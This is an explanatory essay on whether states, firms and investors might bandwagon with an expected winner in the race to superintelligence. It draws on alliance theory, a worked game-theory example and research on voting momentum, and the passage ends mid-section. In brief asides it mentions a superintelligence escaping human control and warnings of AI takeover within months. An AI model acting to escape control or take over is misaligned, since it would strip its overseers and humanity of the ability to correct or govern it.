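# Bandwagoning with expected AI winners as a cause of the AI race

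## What would it mean to bandwagon with AI power that does not exist yet?

In international relations, bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, or the side that looks likely to win, instead of resisting it. The word usually describes how states respond to an advancing army or a growing empire. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the same behaviour towards AI that nobody has built yet, AI so capable that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. If governments, companies, investors and individuals expect such a winner, some of them may help the front-runner in the hope of good treatment afterwards, and their help would lead to such AI being built sooner. Bandwagoning would then be one cause of the AI race, in which actors speed up AI development because they fear or hope that someone will build such AI first.

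The AI race has many other possible causes. A company may hurry to earn revenue, a scientist out of curiosity, and a general out of fear of another country's military. We need some terms to distinguish bandwagoning from these motives, and most of them come from a long debate among scholars about how states choose sides.

### Four responses to a rising power

Balancing means resisting a strong or threatening power, either by building up one's own strength or by allying with others against it. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which set the terms of the modern debate, argues that states generally do this. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes Waltz's reasoning that states care most about keeping their position, so they prefer the weaker of two coalitions, where a strong partner cannot dominate them. By this definition, an American government that races because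 it fears Chinese superintelligence is balancing, and so is a Chinese government that races because it fears American superintelligence.

Bandwagoning is the opposite choice. Schweller traces the term, as a description of alliances, to the same book by Waltz, who credited it to Stephen Van Evera, though it is probably older. Arnold Wolfers had used the word in passing by 1962, and other accounts name Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942) as the origin. Some later theorists kept the word for states that give in to a threat, while Schweller also counts those that join in hope of gain. The wider sense is the one that applies to AI, since an investor who backs a leading AI company is seldom under threat from it. In one of Schweller's examples, from the War of the Spanish Succession, the Italians had no great love for either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs and wanted to be on the winning side.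 They went over to the Habsburgs when the Habsburg army beat the French at Chiari. Anyone choosing sides over superintelligence has to rely on forecasts instead of a result like that one.

Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either one winning. A government that rents American computing power while its ministries run freely downloadable Chinese models is hedging. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that countries without frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) do much to shape its effects on people's lives, contrary to the common view that only American and perhaps Chinese policy matters. Hedging can also be a bargaining tool. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers, meaning countries with real wealth or influence that cannot match the United States or China in frontier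 AI, could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China to secure access to American models. It concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. But if the eventual winner rewards loyalty, a country that hedged will have little loyalty to show.

Buck-passing means leaving the burden of resistance to somebody else. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of the foreign-policy advice that language models give, lists it with bandwagoning as one of the standard alternatives to balancing. A middle power that worries about American dominance in AI, does nothing, and counts on China to prevent it is passing the buck. From outside, this can be hard to tell from bandwagoning. Schweller asks whether Stalin signed the Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 to divert an attack by joining Hitler, or to leave the balancing to France and Britain. He doubts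 that the two aims differ at all.

### The power that nobody holds yet

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why superintelligence might quickly follow AGI. AI systems help with AI research, which produces better systems that help even more. Theorists call this loop an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it a few months before its rivals might widen its lead.

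The most extreme form of AI power would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower all others combined. The main obstacle to such a lead today is nuclear deterrence. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI could remove that obstacle by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence ran them. Some writers expect espionage to eliminate any lead, and sceptics of rapid change point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. If the doubters are right, the winner that bandwagoners expect may never emerge.

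Alliances can still shift on the expectation of AI power alone, mainly because smaller countries have to bargain before anyone wins. Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, no longer need their help, whether that is chips, electricity, money or diplomatic cover. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. While nobody knows who will win, everyone has some reason to insure against losing, but afterwards the winner has little reason to sign. A government that expects a winner but waits for proof may therefore have nothing to offer that the winner still needs.

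States have acted on expected power before. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led states into preventive war. A state that makes the same prediction can respond peacefully by joining the rival early, and its help is real even if the superintelligence it expects never arrives. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction, and those who do have no reason to fight the front-runner or to court it.

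RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race to intensify as AGI gets closer, so it matters how close people think it is. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published much earlier forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

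The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. They then ran several extrapolations, whose central dates for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They say they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, but they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected the reactions. The AI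 researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, while a good number of others were sceptical.

A forecast like this is only partly useful for deciding whom to join, because it gives a date but doesn't identify the likely winner. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trained such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself, which would make it less clear that there was a single leader just as the system came within reach. They advise pausing or slowing down and then seeking an international agreement. The forecast dates have also moved considerably. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding some three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median for roughly that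 milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that had planned its alliances around the 2025 figures would have thought it had years to choose which country to join.

### The thesis, step by step

The claim that bandwagoning drives the AI race has four parts:

1. An actor comes to expect that somebody will win decisively, and forms a view of who.
2. It expects the winner to treat early supporters better than latecomers or opponents.
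3. It gives the expected winner support that speeds development, such as money, chips, energy, skilled people or favourable laws.
4. Others notice the support, or the progress that it pays for, and become more confident of the same winner.

The last step feeds the first, so a small early lead could grow into a large one even if nobody's underlying talent changes. But the chain can break at any step. If several developers stay level, no bandwagon forms. If the winner cannot bind itself to reward its helpers, joining early earns nothing. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise suits the promiser now but will not once power has shifted. Betting on such a promise is called the "Vassal's Wager". Supporters may also offer only flattery and no practical help, such as building data centres. Finally, conspicuous support for one side may frighten the other into redoubling its efforts. That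 response would also speed up the race, but it would be balancing, so a faster race is not in itself evidence of bandwagoning.

*Diplomacy during AI takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the idea plainly. It assumes that within a few years some country will either control superintelligence or lose control of one that causes human extinction. If humanity survives, every other nation will be at the mercy of whoever is in charge. The post predicts that countries will therefore seek "ASI-proof alliances" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) with the likeliest winner, to gain some say over what the system does. As the likely winner becomes more obvious, countries will flock to it, but some will have invested too much in a rival to switch and will try to slow the leader down instead. The post gives a more than 5 per cent chance that a global nuclear war would result from nuclear-armed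 states facing disempowerment.

This is conjecture about governments that mostly have not begun to think this way, as the post acknowledges. It attributes joining to fear of disempowerment and says little about spoils. It explains why a country would want to join better than why joining would hasten superintelligence, since it expects many countries to begin by founding AI safety institutes, which need not have that effect. *Diplomacy during AI takeoff* also allows that states might instead see the danger of the race and agree to slow down, or pool their efforts in one global project. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the dominant power, in which case the state or company that others had joined because they expected it to win would have no favours to give any of them.

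### Telling a joiner from a customer

Many motives can speed up AI development, so a statement or act should count as bandwagoning only if it assumes there will be a decisive winner, ties some reward or protection to having joined that winner, and comes with support that makes development faster.

Much of the loudest talk about the AI race assumes a decisive winner but isn't about siding with a stronger power. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), but he means to lead the winning side rather than join another country's. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) rebuts a similar argument, that superintelligence may confer a decisive military advantage, so a race is inevitable and hopes of cooperation are naive. A government that acts on this argument is trying to build superintelligence first. The argument becomes relevant to bandwagoning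 when a third country believes it and considers which of the two racers to help.

A country may instead buy AI because it is useful. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is the race to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case. Certain military uses may require a model that is milliseconds faster than the enemy's, but in manufacturing, health care or shipping, a model close to the frontier is good enough. A health ministry that follows this advice and signs a large contract with an American developer does speed up AI a little, because its fees help to pay for the next model. But it expects shorter waiting lists in return, whoever wins the race, and it can change supplier when the contract ends. If it became certain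 that no one would ever gain a decisive lead, it would still sign the contract, whereas a joiner would no longer have a reason to pay more than the service was worth.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Forethought discusses a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips and receive continued access to frontier AI in return. This seems to have all three marks of bandwagoning: the chips speed development, the access depends on supplying them, and part of the worry behind the deal is that an American superintelligence could dominate everyone. But in the same proposal, the middle powers demand kill switches on American data centres, in case Washington changes its mind once it no longer needs them. A country that insists on a means of enforcement is helping the likely winner without trusting it to keep its side of the bargain, which is somewhere between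 bandwagoning and hedging.

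## Why would anyone join the stronger side instead of resisting it?

A country that joins the likely winner gives up its chance of stopping it. Scholars of alliances have mostly thought that governments see this danger and resist, while statesmen have mostly expected them to join the stronger side. Schweller cites Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, who warned the cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell to the Soviet Union, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. He also cites Napoleon and Hitler, who both counted on each victory to make the next one easier. Even if such beliefs are false, a government that expects others to join the leader in AI has a reason to hurry so that it looks like the leader.

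### Why resistance looked safer

Waltz gave the simplest version of the scholars' case, which is that secondary states, if they can choose freely, "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side that threatens them". The weaker coalition also appreciates new members more because it needs them more. A note to *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt, 1988) includes Waltz's condition that the weaker coalition must be able to gather enough strength to deter an attack. That was a fair assumption for most of modern European history, but it is much less safe when people expect the leader to become unbeatable.

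Waltz's theory relies on selection, as Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, and does not assume that governments are always clever enough to follow this logic. States often ignore the balance of power, and the international system punishes those that do, while states that behave sensibly usually prosper. A few governments that joined a conqueror and suffered for it would therefore support the theory. But selection needs many rounds of competition, so that survivors can learn from others' failures. If a decisive strategic advantage in AI ended the competition for good, a country that had joined the wrong side or failed to resist in time would have no later chance to apply the lesson.

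The political scientist Stephen Walt agreed that states usually resist, and his reasons in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) are close to Waltz's. A state that fails to curb a potential hegemon (a power able to dominate the rest) before it grows too strong risks its own survival, and a state that allies with the dominant power has to trust in its "continued benevolence". A newcomer also has more influence in the coalition that needs it more. Walt's book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states respond to threats rather than to power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its total resources, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive others believe its intentions to be.

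The lopsided coalitions of the two world wars were a puzzle for Waltz's version, because states that simply joined the weaker side should have formed roughly even ones. By Walt's figures, Germany and Austria had 19.2 per cent of world industrial production in the First World War, and the countries fighting them had 51.7 per cent once the United States had replaced Russia. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. Walt's explanation is that states opposed Germany because it was more dangerous, even though it was the weaker side.

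Under Walt's theory, how states respond to an AI leader would depend as much on who the leader is as on how far ahead it is. The same American models might alarm China and reassure Japan. Geography probably matters less than it did in Walt's cases, because cyberattacks don't depend on physical proximity, so perceived intentions would matter more.

Walt found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, but he described three conditions that make a state more likely to join the threatening side: it is too weak to affect the outcome, it can find no credible allies, or the war has already entered what Schweller calls its "mopping-up" stage. Much of the world could easily meet all three conditions in AI. A small country that expects an American or Chinese superintelligence cannot build frontier AI itself, the only ally strong enough to protect it may be the other superpower, and it may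 think the race is almost over.

Two of his other findings suggest limits on what a patron could achieve. He concluded that economic and military aid makes existing alliances work better but rarely creates one between states without common interests. Cheap access to a frontier model should therefore strengthen existing partnerships more often than it creates new ones. He also thought that in a world where states bandwagon, empires would be easy to build but fragile, because each success would attract joiners and a minor setback might start a wave of defections. An AI leader whose partners had joined only because they expected it to win could lose them after one disappointing model.

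Joining also requires more trust than resisting. According to Wikisum's notes on Walt's book, which graduate students wrote for one another, Walt argued that partners in a balancing alliance have little need to prove their good faith, because each is defending itself. In a bandwagoning alliance, the stronger partner has to make a sacrifice to show it will not turn on the weaker one.

### Joining for gain

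Schweller called Walt's theory impressive but thought its main finding followed largely from a definition. Walt defines bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger, so a state has to be in danger before it can count as either balancing or bandwagoning. Every state in the two regions he surveyed, the Middle East and Southwest Asia, faced an external threat throughout the period. Borrowing a comparison from Arnold Wolfers, Schweller noted that nearly everyone in a burning house runs for the exit, which reveals little about where they would go if there were no fire.

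States that face no threat also choose sides, and Schweller thinks many of them join the stronger side because they hope to gain something. Walt had already named a share of the spoils as one motive for bandwagoning, but Schweller objects that a theory about responses to threats can't account for it. He would call a state that gives in under pressure a capitulator and reserve "bandwagoning" for states that join willingly, like delegates at an American party convention who back the likely nominee because they hope for jobs. He adds that states forced to join make poor allies because they leave at the first opportunity.

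He also describes a motive between fear and greed. If war is coming and a state must choose between two sides that threaten it equally, it may join the stronger one because the greatest danger is being on the losing side. This may fit AI better than either of the usual motives. A government could have no particular quarrel with Washington or Beijing and still dread belonging to the camp that reaches superintelligence second.

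Schweller expects bandwagoning to be common partly because balancing takes armies and money, and most states would rather avoid it, whereas bandwagoners "rarely" bear such costs and expect to gain. The difference looks large in AI, where a middle power would need enormous sums to build a rival to the leading laboratories and far less to sign an agreement with one of them. But joining can prove disastrous later, as in Schweller's example of Mussolini's Italy, which joined what looked like the stronger side and was crushed when the United States entered the war and made that side the weaker one. A state that joins also gives up some freedom in foreign policy, although Schweller replies that almost every state must serve someone in the end.

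He distinguishes four kinds of bandwagoning. In jackal bandwagoning, a dissatisfied lesser state follows a powerful expansionist one for a share of the spoils. The leader may reward the jackal just for staying out of the opposing coalition, even if it doesn't need the jackal's help. Similarly, an AI leader might court a country that makes chipmaking equipment more to keep the machines from its rival than to buy them. Some jackals also want to grow strong enough on the spoils to resist the leader if it later turns on them.

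Piling on happens when the outcome of a war is clear. Latecomers want a share of the winnings, or fear that the victors will punish anyone who stood aside. This kind of bandwagoning matters least as a cause of the AI race, because little development would be left to speed up by the time a winner was certain.

In wave-of-the-future bandwagoning, people join a side because they think history is going its way, not because they are bribed or threatened. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan thought some of communism's followers hoped to survive by joining early, while it was "still the movement of the future". Schweller thinks the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won the Soviet Union more converts than its military pressure ever could. Sputnik was a display of technical skill, and a startling AI model might sway foreign governments in much the same way.

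The last kind of bandwagoning is contagion, which American officials called the domino effect. An outside event prompts one state to act, its action influences its neighbours, and the process speeds up. The effect can be benign, as when Jordan, Syria and Lebanon reportedly sought arrangements similar to the 1993 accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. In AI, a government might sign with a patron because the country next door had just done so, without having formed any view about superintelligence.

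Schweller holds that the prospect of gain motivates all four kinds of bandwagoning. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of piling on, in which some latecomers join only to escape punishment. The definition therefore seems to need fear as well as gain.

### Measuring what a state wants

If motives differ this much, a theory of alliances needs a way to predict which states will join the stronger side. Schweller proposes measuring a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much it would sacrifice to gain more of what it values and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to keep what it already has. A negative result describes a satisfied state, and a positive one describes a revisionist state, meaning one that wants to change the existing order. He uses this measure to sort states into four types, each named after an animal. The numbers below, on a scale from 0 to 10, are invented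 to show how the sorting works.

| State | *x*: will pay to gain | *y*: will pay to keep | *x* − *y* | Usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 2 | 9 | −7 | Resists, or leaves resistance to others |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the trend or keeps its distance |
| Jackal | 9 | 7 | +2 | Follows a leader for a share of the gains |
| Wolf | 10 | 1 | +9 | Takes great risks to expand |

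Wolves do not bandwagon, because they lead the side that others join. Jackals are more cautious because they have something to lose, and they will follow a lion that is close to victory as readily as they follow a wolf. Lambs are weak, or their governments lack support at home, and they often join out of fear. They may also keep their distance from both sides, hoping that the predator will attack them last. By then it may have exhausted itself, quarrelled with its partners, or frightened stronger states into action. Waiting is a reasonable strategy against an army that takes one country at a time, but it would help much less against a superintelligence that gave its owner power over every country at once.

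Subtracting *y* from *x* hides how large each one is, and Schweller's descriptions of the animals depend on those sizes as well as on the gap between them. A state with *x* at 8 and *y* at 9 scores −1, like the lamb in the table, yet it would fight hard for what it has. Schweller also admits that "status quo" and "revisionist" are hard to pin down. Unless an analyst can estimate both *x* and *y* before a state chooses sides, the measure can't predict the choice and can only relabel it afterwards.

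Even so, Schweller's account considers how satisfied the joiner is with the present order, which the others leave out. Satisfied states join the coalition defending the status quo, even when it is the stronger side, while dissatisfied states join a rising revisionist power. With AI, it's harder to tell which coalition is defending the status quo. The United States may want to preserve most of the existing order, but superintelligence could overturn that order whoever built it. A satisfied country that expects such an upheaval can't keep its position by defending the status quo, so it might start to act like one of Schweller's "jackals", states that join the stronger side for a share of the gains.

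### The ruler's enemies at home

The discussion so far has treated each country as a single actor with a single set of interests. Several of Walt's critics objected to this. Deborah Larson, whose work Schweller summarises, assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power. A weak regime can gain by joining a threatening great power, which may then send it money, undercut its domestic rivals and stop trying to subvert it. The regime may also take on some of the great power's air of invincibility. Larson's approach is meant to explain why strong states sometimes bandwagon and weak ones sometimes balance.

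Steven David reached a similar conclusion about leaders in the developing world, who may have more to fear from a coup than from an invasion. In what he calls omnibalancing, they appease a lesser enemy, often a foreign one, so they can resist the enemy most likely to remove them from power. Jack Levy and Michael Barnett stress resources, arguing that such leaders form alliances to get economic and military help they urgently need, often for purposes at home.

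On these accounts, a president might offer a foreign company land and electricity for its data centres in exchange for surveillance software or hard currency, without considering who will control superintelligence. Such a bargain would speed up AI development, but it would not count as bandwagoning, which requires the joiner to expect a decisive winner.

Schweller thinks Walt answered these critics well. Regimes without legitimacy or working institutions are weak states, and Walt had already said that weak states are more likely to bandwagon. A ruler who appeases a foreign power to survive a domestic enemy is still resisting the most dangerous threat. Walt had also tested whether aid wins allies and found little evidence that it does. His survey of the Middle East and Southwest Asia was broader than anything his critics had done. Another critic, Robert Kaufman, argued that democracies were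 slow to balance against Hitler even though the danger was plain. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939.

If joining a foreign power can count as balancing whenever the ruler has a worse enemy at home, few alliances could contradict the theory. John Vasquez later accused realists as a school of rescuing a failing theory with this kind of amendment. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, answered that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement among realists for decay and had overlooked much of the relevant research. In the same exchange, Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, observed that states have clearly both balanced and bandwagoned, and that the useful question is under what conditions they choose one or the other.

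### How much power is too much

One answer is that the choice depends on how much power the leader already has. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, plots a state's security (its probability of survival) against its share of the system's total power. The curve rises, falls and then rises again.

While a state is weak, gaining power makes it more secure, because it becomes a more useful ally and its enemies decide that organising against it is not worth the trouble. Some states oppose it and others join it, but the net effect is to make it safer, so Fiammenghi calls bandwagoning the prevailing tendency at this stage. As the state grows, its partners eventually have all the protection they need and begin to worry about its control over them. Some leave, its rivals grow bolder, and neutral countries realise that they must pick a side before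 it is too late. Further growth now makes the state less safe. But if it keeps growing until no possible coalition could defeat it, resistance becomes pointless, the others submit, and its security rises again.

Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at about one third of the military capabilities in the system. He takes the figure from Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of Europe between 1495 and 1999, which found that other states balanced against continental powers at around that level. In principle, the second turning point, which he calls the absolute security threshold, should be 50 per cent, where the leader is as strong as everyone else combined. He lowers it to about 45 per cent because coalitions are hard to form and never use their full strength.

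| Share of military capabilities | Prevailing response | Effect of further growth on the leader's security |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Bandwagoning | Rises |
| About 33% to 45% | Balancing | Falls |
| Above about 45% | Bandwagoning | Rises |

These figures are rough. Fiammenghi concedes that the one-third mark may look somewhat arbitrary, and says it should be higher where two great powers dominate, as the United States and China do in AI. Naval powers have provoked much less balancing than land powers. Institutions or nuclear weapons might flatten or steepen the curve, and he would draw a flat line for today's European states, which do not expect to fight one another. He also judges the response by its net effect on the leader's security, not by how many states join or oppose it. An AI leader could be in serious danger from one determined nuclear power even if dozens of small countries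 joined its side.

Between the two thresholds, a leader can soften opposition by hiding its aims, spreading an attractive ideology or paying subsidies. Fiammenghi expects the subsidies to grow as the danger to the leader grows, and to shrink once the leader has passed the absolute threshold and no longer needs them. Other states can foresee this and may turn against the leader while they still can.

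The curve relates a state's security to its level of power but ignores how quickly the state reached that level. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing will fail if a hegemon rises too fast for others to organise. An intelligence explosion is close to the extreme case of such a rise. A country might hold a quarter of the world's military power one year and an overwhelming share the next, and spend only weeks in the range where other states are supposed to resist it.

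### If one actor is expected to win

Suppose most governments come to believe that one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI within a few years. By Waltz's reasoning, they should resist it now, while a coalition could still catch up or hold it back. If no coalition could, his condition for balancing is not met, and his theory gives them no reason to prefer the weaker side. For Walt, the response depends on who the leader is. Countries that find it menacing should resist unless they are weak and isolated, and countries that trust it have nothing to balance against. Schweller would expect countries that hope to profit from a new order to bandwagon early, whether or not the leader threatens them. Larson and David would look at which rulers need a patron to stay in office.

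The theories disagree most clearly about what happens as the lead grows. Waltz's theory predicts that a clearer lead will bring more resistance, Walt's predicts the same when the leader also looks dangerous, and Schweller's predicts that more states will join the leader. Fiammenghi's curve includes both responses, but the forecast of a decisive advantage makes it hard to say which one applies. A government that thinks it can still stop the leader has the most reason to resist just before the leader crosses the absolute threshold, while one that thinks the crossing is certain has reason to submit early, when it still has something to offer. Two governments could therefore accept the same forecast about AI and respond in opposite ways because they disagree about whether sabotage or cutting off chips would work.

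Many would probably avoid the choice. Chong's *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance* criticises treating balancing and bandwagoning as the main or only routes to security, and Fiammenghi lists hiding, hedging and binding among the alternatives. Companies and investors fit these theories even less well. Waltz and Walt wrote about states, which have no authority above them to enforce promises. A shareholder in an AI company can rely on courts and contracts, at least until someone becomes powerful enough to ignore them. Shareholders are also usually after profit, which is closer to Schweller's account of bandwagoning.

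The same act can also fit two theories. If a rich American ally helps the United States pull further ahead in AI by sending it advanced chips, Walt could call this balancing against China, and Schweller could call it joining the likely winner. The two theories make different predictions if China becomes less threatening while the United States remains the favourite. If Walt is right, the ally should then lose interest in helping, but if Schweller is right, it should keep sending chips for as long as it expects a reward.

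## When does it pay to join an expected winner early?

A government considering joining early has to weigh the reward against the danger that its own help creates, and guess how many others will also join early. A small example shows how these factors fit together. All its numbers are assumptions meant to illustrate the reasoning, not predictions.

### Five states and one patron

Suppose that five identical states can each support A, a patron (a state or company that others join because they expect it to win). The chance of a disaster, such as AI escaping human control, is 10 per cent, plus 2 percentage points for each state that joins, because joiners help A to hurry. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If no disaster happens, A's chance of winning is 50 per cent, plus 5 percentage points for each state that joins.

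A neutral state gets 4, whoever wins. If none of the five joins, each can expect 0.90 × 4 = 3.60. A state that joins alone gets 10 if A wins and 1 if A loses, so it can expect

0.88 × (0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1) = 5.24.

Joining is clearly better, and the other four can do the same sum. But A has only so much to share out. Once all five have joined, the reward for each has shrunk to 4, and each can expect

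0.80 × (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 2.60.

No state can improve on this by leaving. A lone holdout would be isolated and get only 2, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × 2 = 1.64. Every state joins, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

For the cases in between, the table below uses two more assumptions: the reward falls in equal steps from 10 to 4 as more states join, and a neutral state's payoff falls in equal steps from 4 to 2.

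| Other states that have joined | Reward for joining, if A wins | Expected payoff from joining | Expected payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.24 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 4.73 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.12 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.40 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.60 | 1.64 |

Early joiners benefit only until a fourth state joins. With three states in, each expects 4.12, compared with 3.60 if nobody had joined. A fourth joiner leaves them all expecting less than 3.60. The first three would therefore like A to stop recruiting, but A gains from every new supporter, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 45 per cent with no joiners to 60 per cent with five.

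### Changing the assumptions

The first state joins because of the reward. If a lone joiner got 6 instead of 10, it could expect 0.88 × (0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1) = 3.30, which is less than the 3.60 from staying neutral, so no state would want to join first. A bandwagon might still form. If the reward fell in equal steps from 6 to 4 as more states joined, a state that expected just one other to join would do slightly better by joining too (3.18 against 3.08). All five staying out and all five joining would then both be stable, and the outcome would depend on what each state expected the others to do. Doubt about A's honesty has the same effect as a smaller reward. If a broken promise left the joiner with 1, a lone state with an offer of 10 would stay out unless it thought A at least 62 per cent likely to keep its promise.

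How much the penalty for holdouts matters depends on the size of the reward. If a neutral state always got 4, however many others had joined, four states would still join, the fourth only just (3.40 for joining against 3.36 for staying out), and the fifth would stay out. With a reward of 6, however, a bandwagon lasts only because of the penalty, and without it every state would stay out whatever the others did.

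The five end up worse off mainly because they share the reward, not because joining adds danger. If joining did not raise the chance of disaster at all, all five would still join, and each would expect about 2.9. If A could give each of them the full 10, each would expect 6.20, even with twice the original risk of disaster. How quickly the reward shrinks as more countries join probably depends on what it is. A patron can give a fifth country access to its models without taking much from the other four, but only one country can have the deciding voice in how a superintelligence behaves.

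The result reverses if a disaster is counted as much worse than backing a loser. The example gives disaster a value of 0, only one point below backing a loser, even though a disaster might kill everyone. If its value is −100 instead, the extra 2 percentage points of risk lower each joiner's expected payoff by 2 units, while joining gains a state at most 1.65 in any row of the table. Every state then stays neutral, whatever the others do. Two governments could therefore give opposite answers to the same offer if one takes the danger seriously and the other thinks it is science fiction. The example assumes that help makes disaster more likely, and models of developers who cut safety work to get ahead are an attempt to explain why it would.

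### Tipping when states differ

Real states differ in their thresholds, the chance of victory at which each decides to join. At the example's payoffs, a lone joiner offered 10 would accept once it thought A's chance of winning with its help was above about 34 per cent. If it were offered 6, its threshold would be about 62 per cent.

Suppose that five states have thresholds of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, that A starts with a chance of 0.50, and that each joiner still adds 0.05. The first state joins at once and raises A's chance to 0.55. That is enough for the second state to join, which brings in the third, and so on until all five have joined and A's chance is 0.75. If the first state's threshold were 0.52 instead, A's starting chance would be below every threshold and no state would join.

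Someone who interviewed all five governments could easily miss a difference that small. A could also get around it by persuading the most willing state that A's chance was 0.52, perhaps with an impressive demonstration of a new model. The rest would follow, and A's true chance would end up well above that exaggerated figure.

The process can also run backwards. If each state leaves when A's chance drops below its threshold, a setback that lowers that chance from 0.75 to 0.69 drives away the fifth state, then the fourth, and eventually all of them. Walt expected this fragility in a world where states bandwagon. However, support for AI may be harder to withdraw than an army, because a government can stop selling chips to A but the chips A already has will keep working.

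Polls on American presidential nominations can help test whether expectations shift support, because they ask people both whom they want and whom they expect to win. *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns* (Bartels 1985) used surveys from the 1980 contest. Early that year, 63 per cent of the Democrats and independents who expected Jimmy Carter to win the Democratic nomination also wanted him to, against 7 per cent of those who did not expect him to win. Part of this gap was wishful thinking, since people tend to expect victory for a candidate they already like. Bartels separated the two effects and estimated that a one-point rise in an undecided voter's chance of expecting a Carter victory raised the chance of preferring him by a little over a third of a point. The effect of preferences on expectations was nearly twice as large.

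Bandwagoning is hard to identify from what people say. An official who predicts that America will win the AI race may do so because they already wanted to side with America. Bartels found that expectations about who would win affected voters' preferences in close, volatile campaigns but had almost no effect when one candidate was far ahead. If governments behave like voters in this respect, AI bandwagons should form while the race still looks open.

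Convention delegates respond to a candidate's trend as well as to the candidate's current support. Collat, Kelley and Rogowski (1981), in *The End Game in Presidential Nominations*, found that a simple rule accounts well for the results of multi-ballot conventions held under majority rule between 1848 and 1948. The rule would also have picked the winner of every contested nomination from 1952 to the time of writing, before any candidate had a majority in the Associated Press's polls of delegates. They concluded that delegates interpret the same objective cues in similar ways, and that the direction of the voting is an important one. By analogy, a Chinese developer that had halved America's lead in a year might attract more support than its current position would justify.

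People may follow others' choices even when there is no reward for joining the winner. *A Theory of Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Ali and Kartik, 2006) models an election in which people vote one after another and some are unsure which of two candidates is better. Each voter has private information and can see the earlier votes, so early votes influence later ones. A health ministry that chose an American AI supplier because three better-informed neighbours had done so would be imitating them in much the same way, not bandwagoning.

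### What a supporter can charge

Philip Straffin's *The Bandwagon Curve* (1977) is about when uncommitted delegates at a party convention should commit to a candidate. Straffin measures power by how often a delegate or bloc would supply the deciding vote if everyone lined up in a random order. Delegates should join a bloc when their votes would add more power to the bloc than the delegates have on their own.

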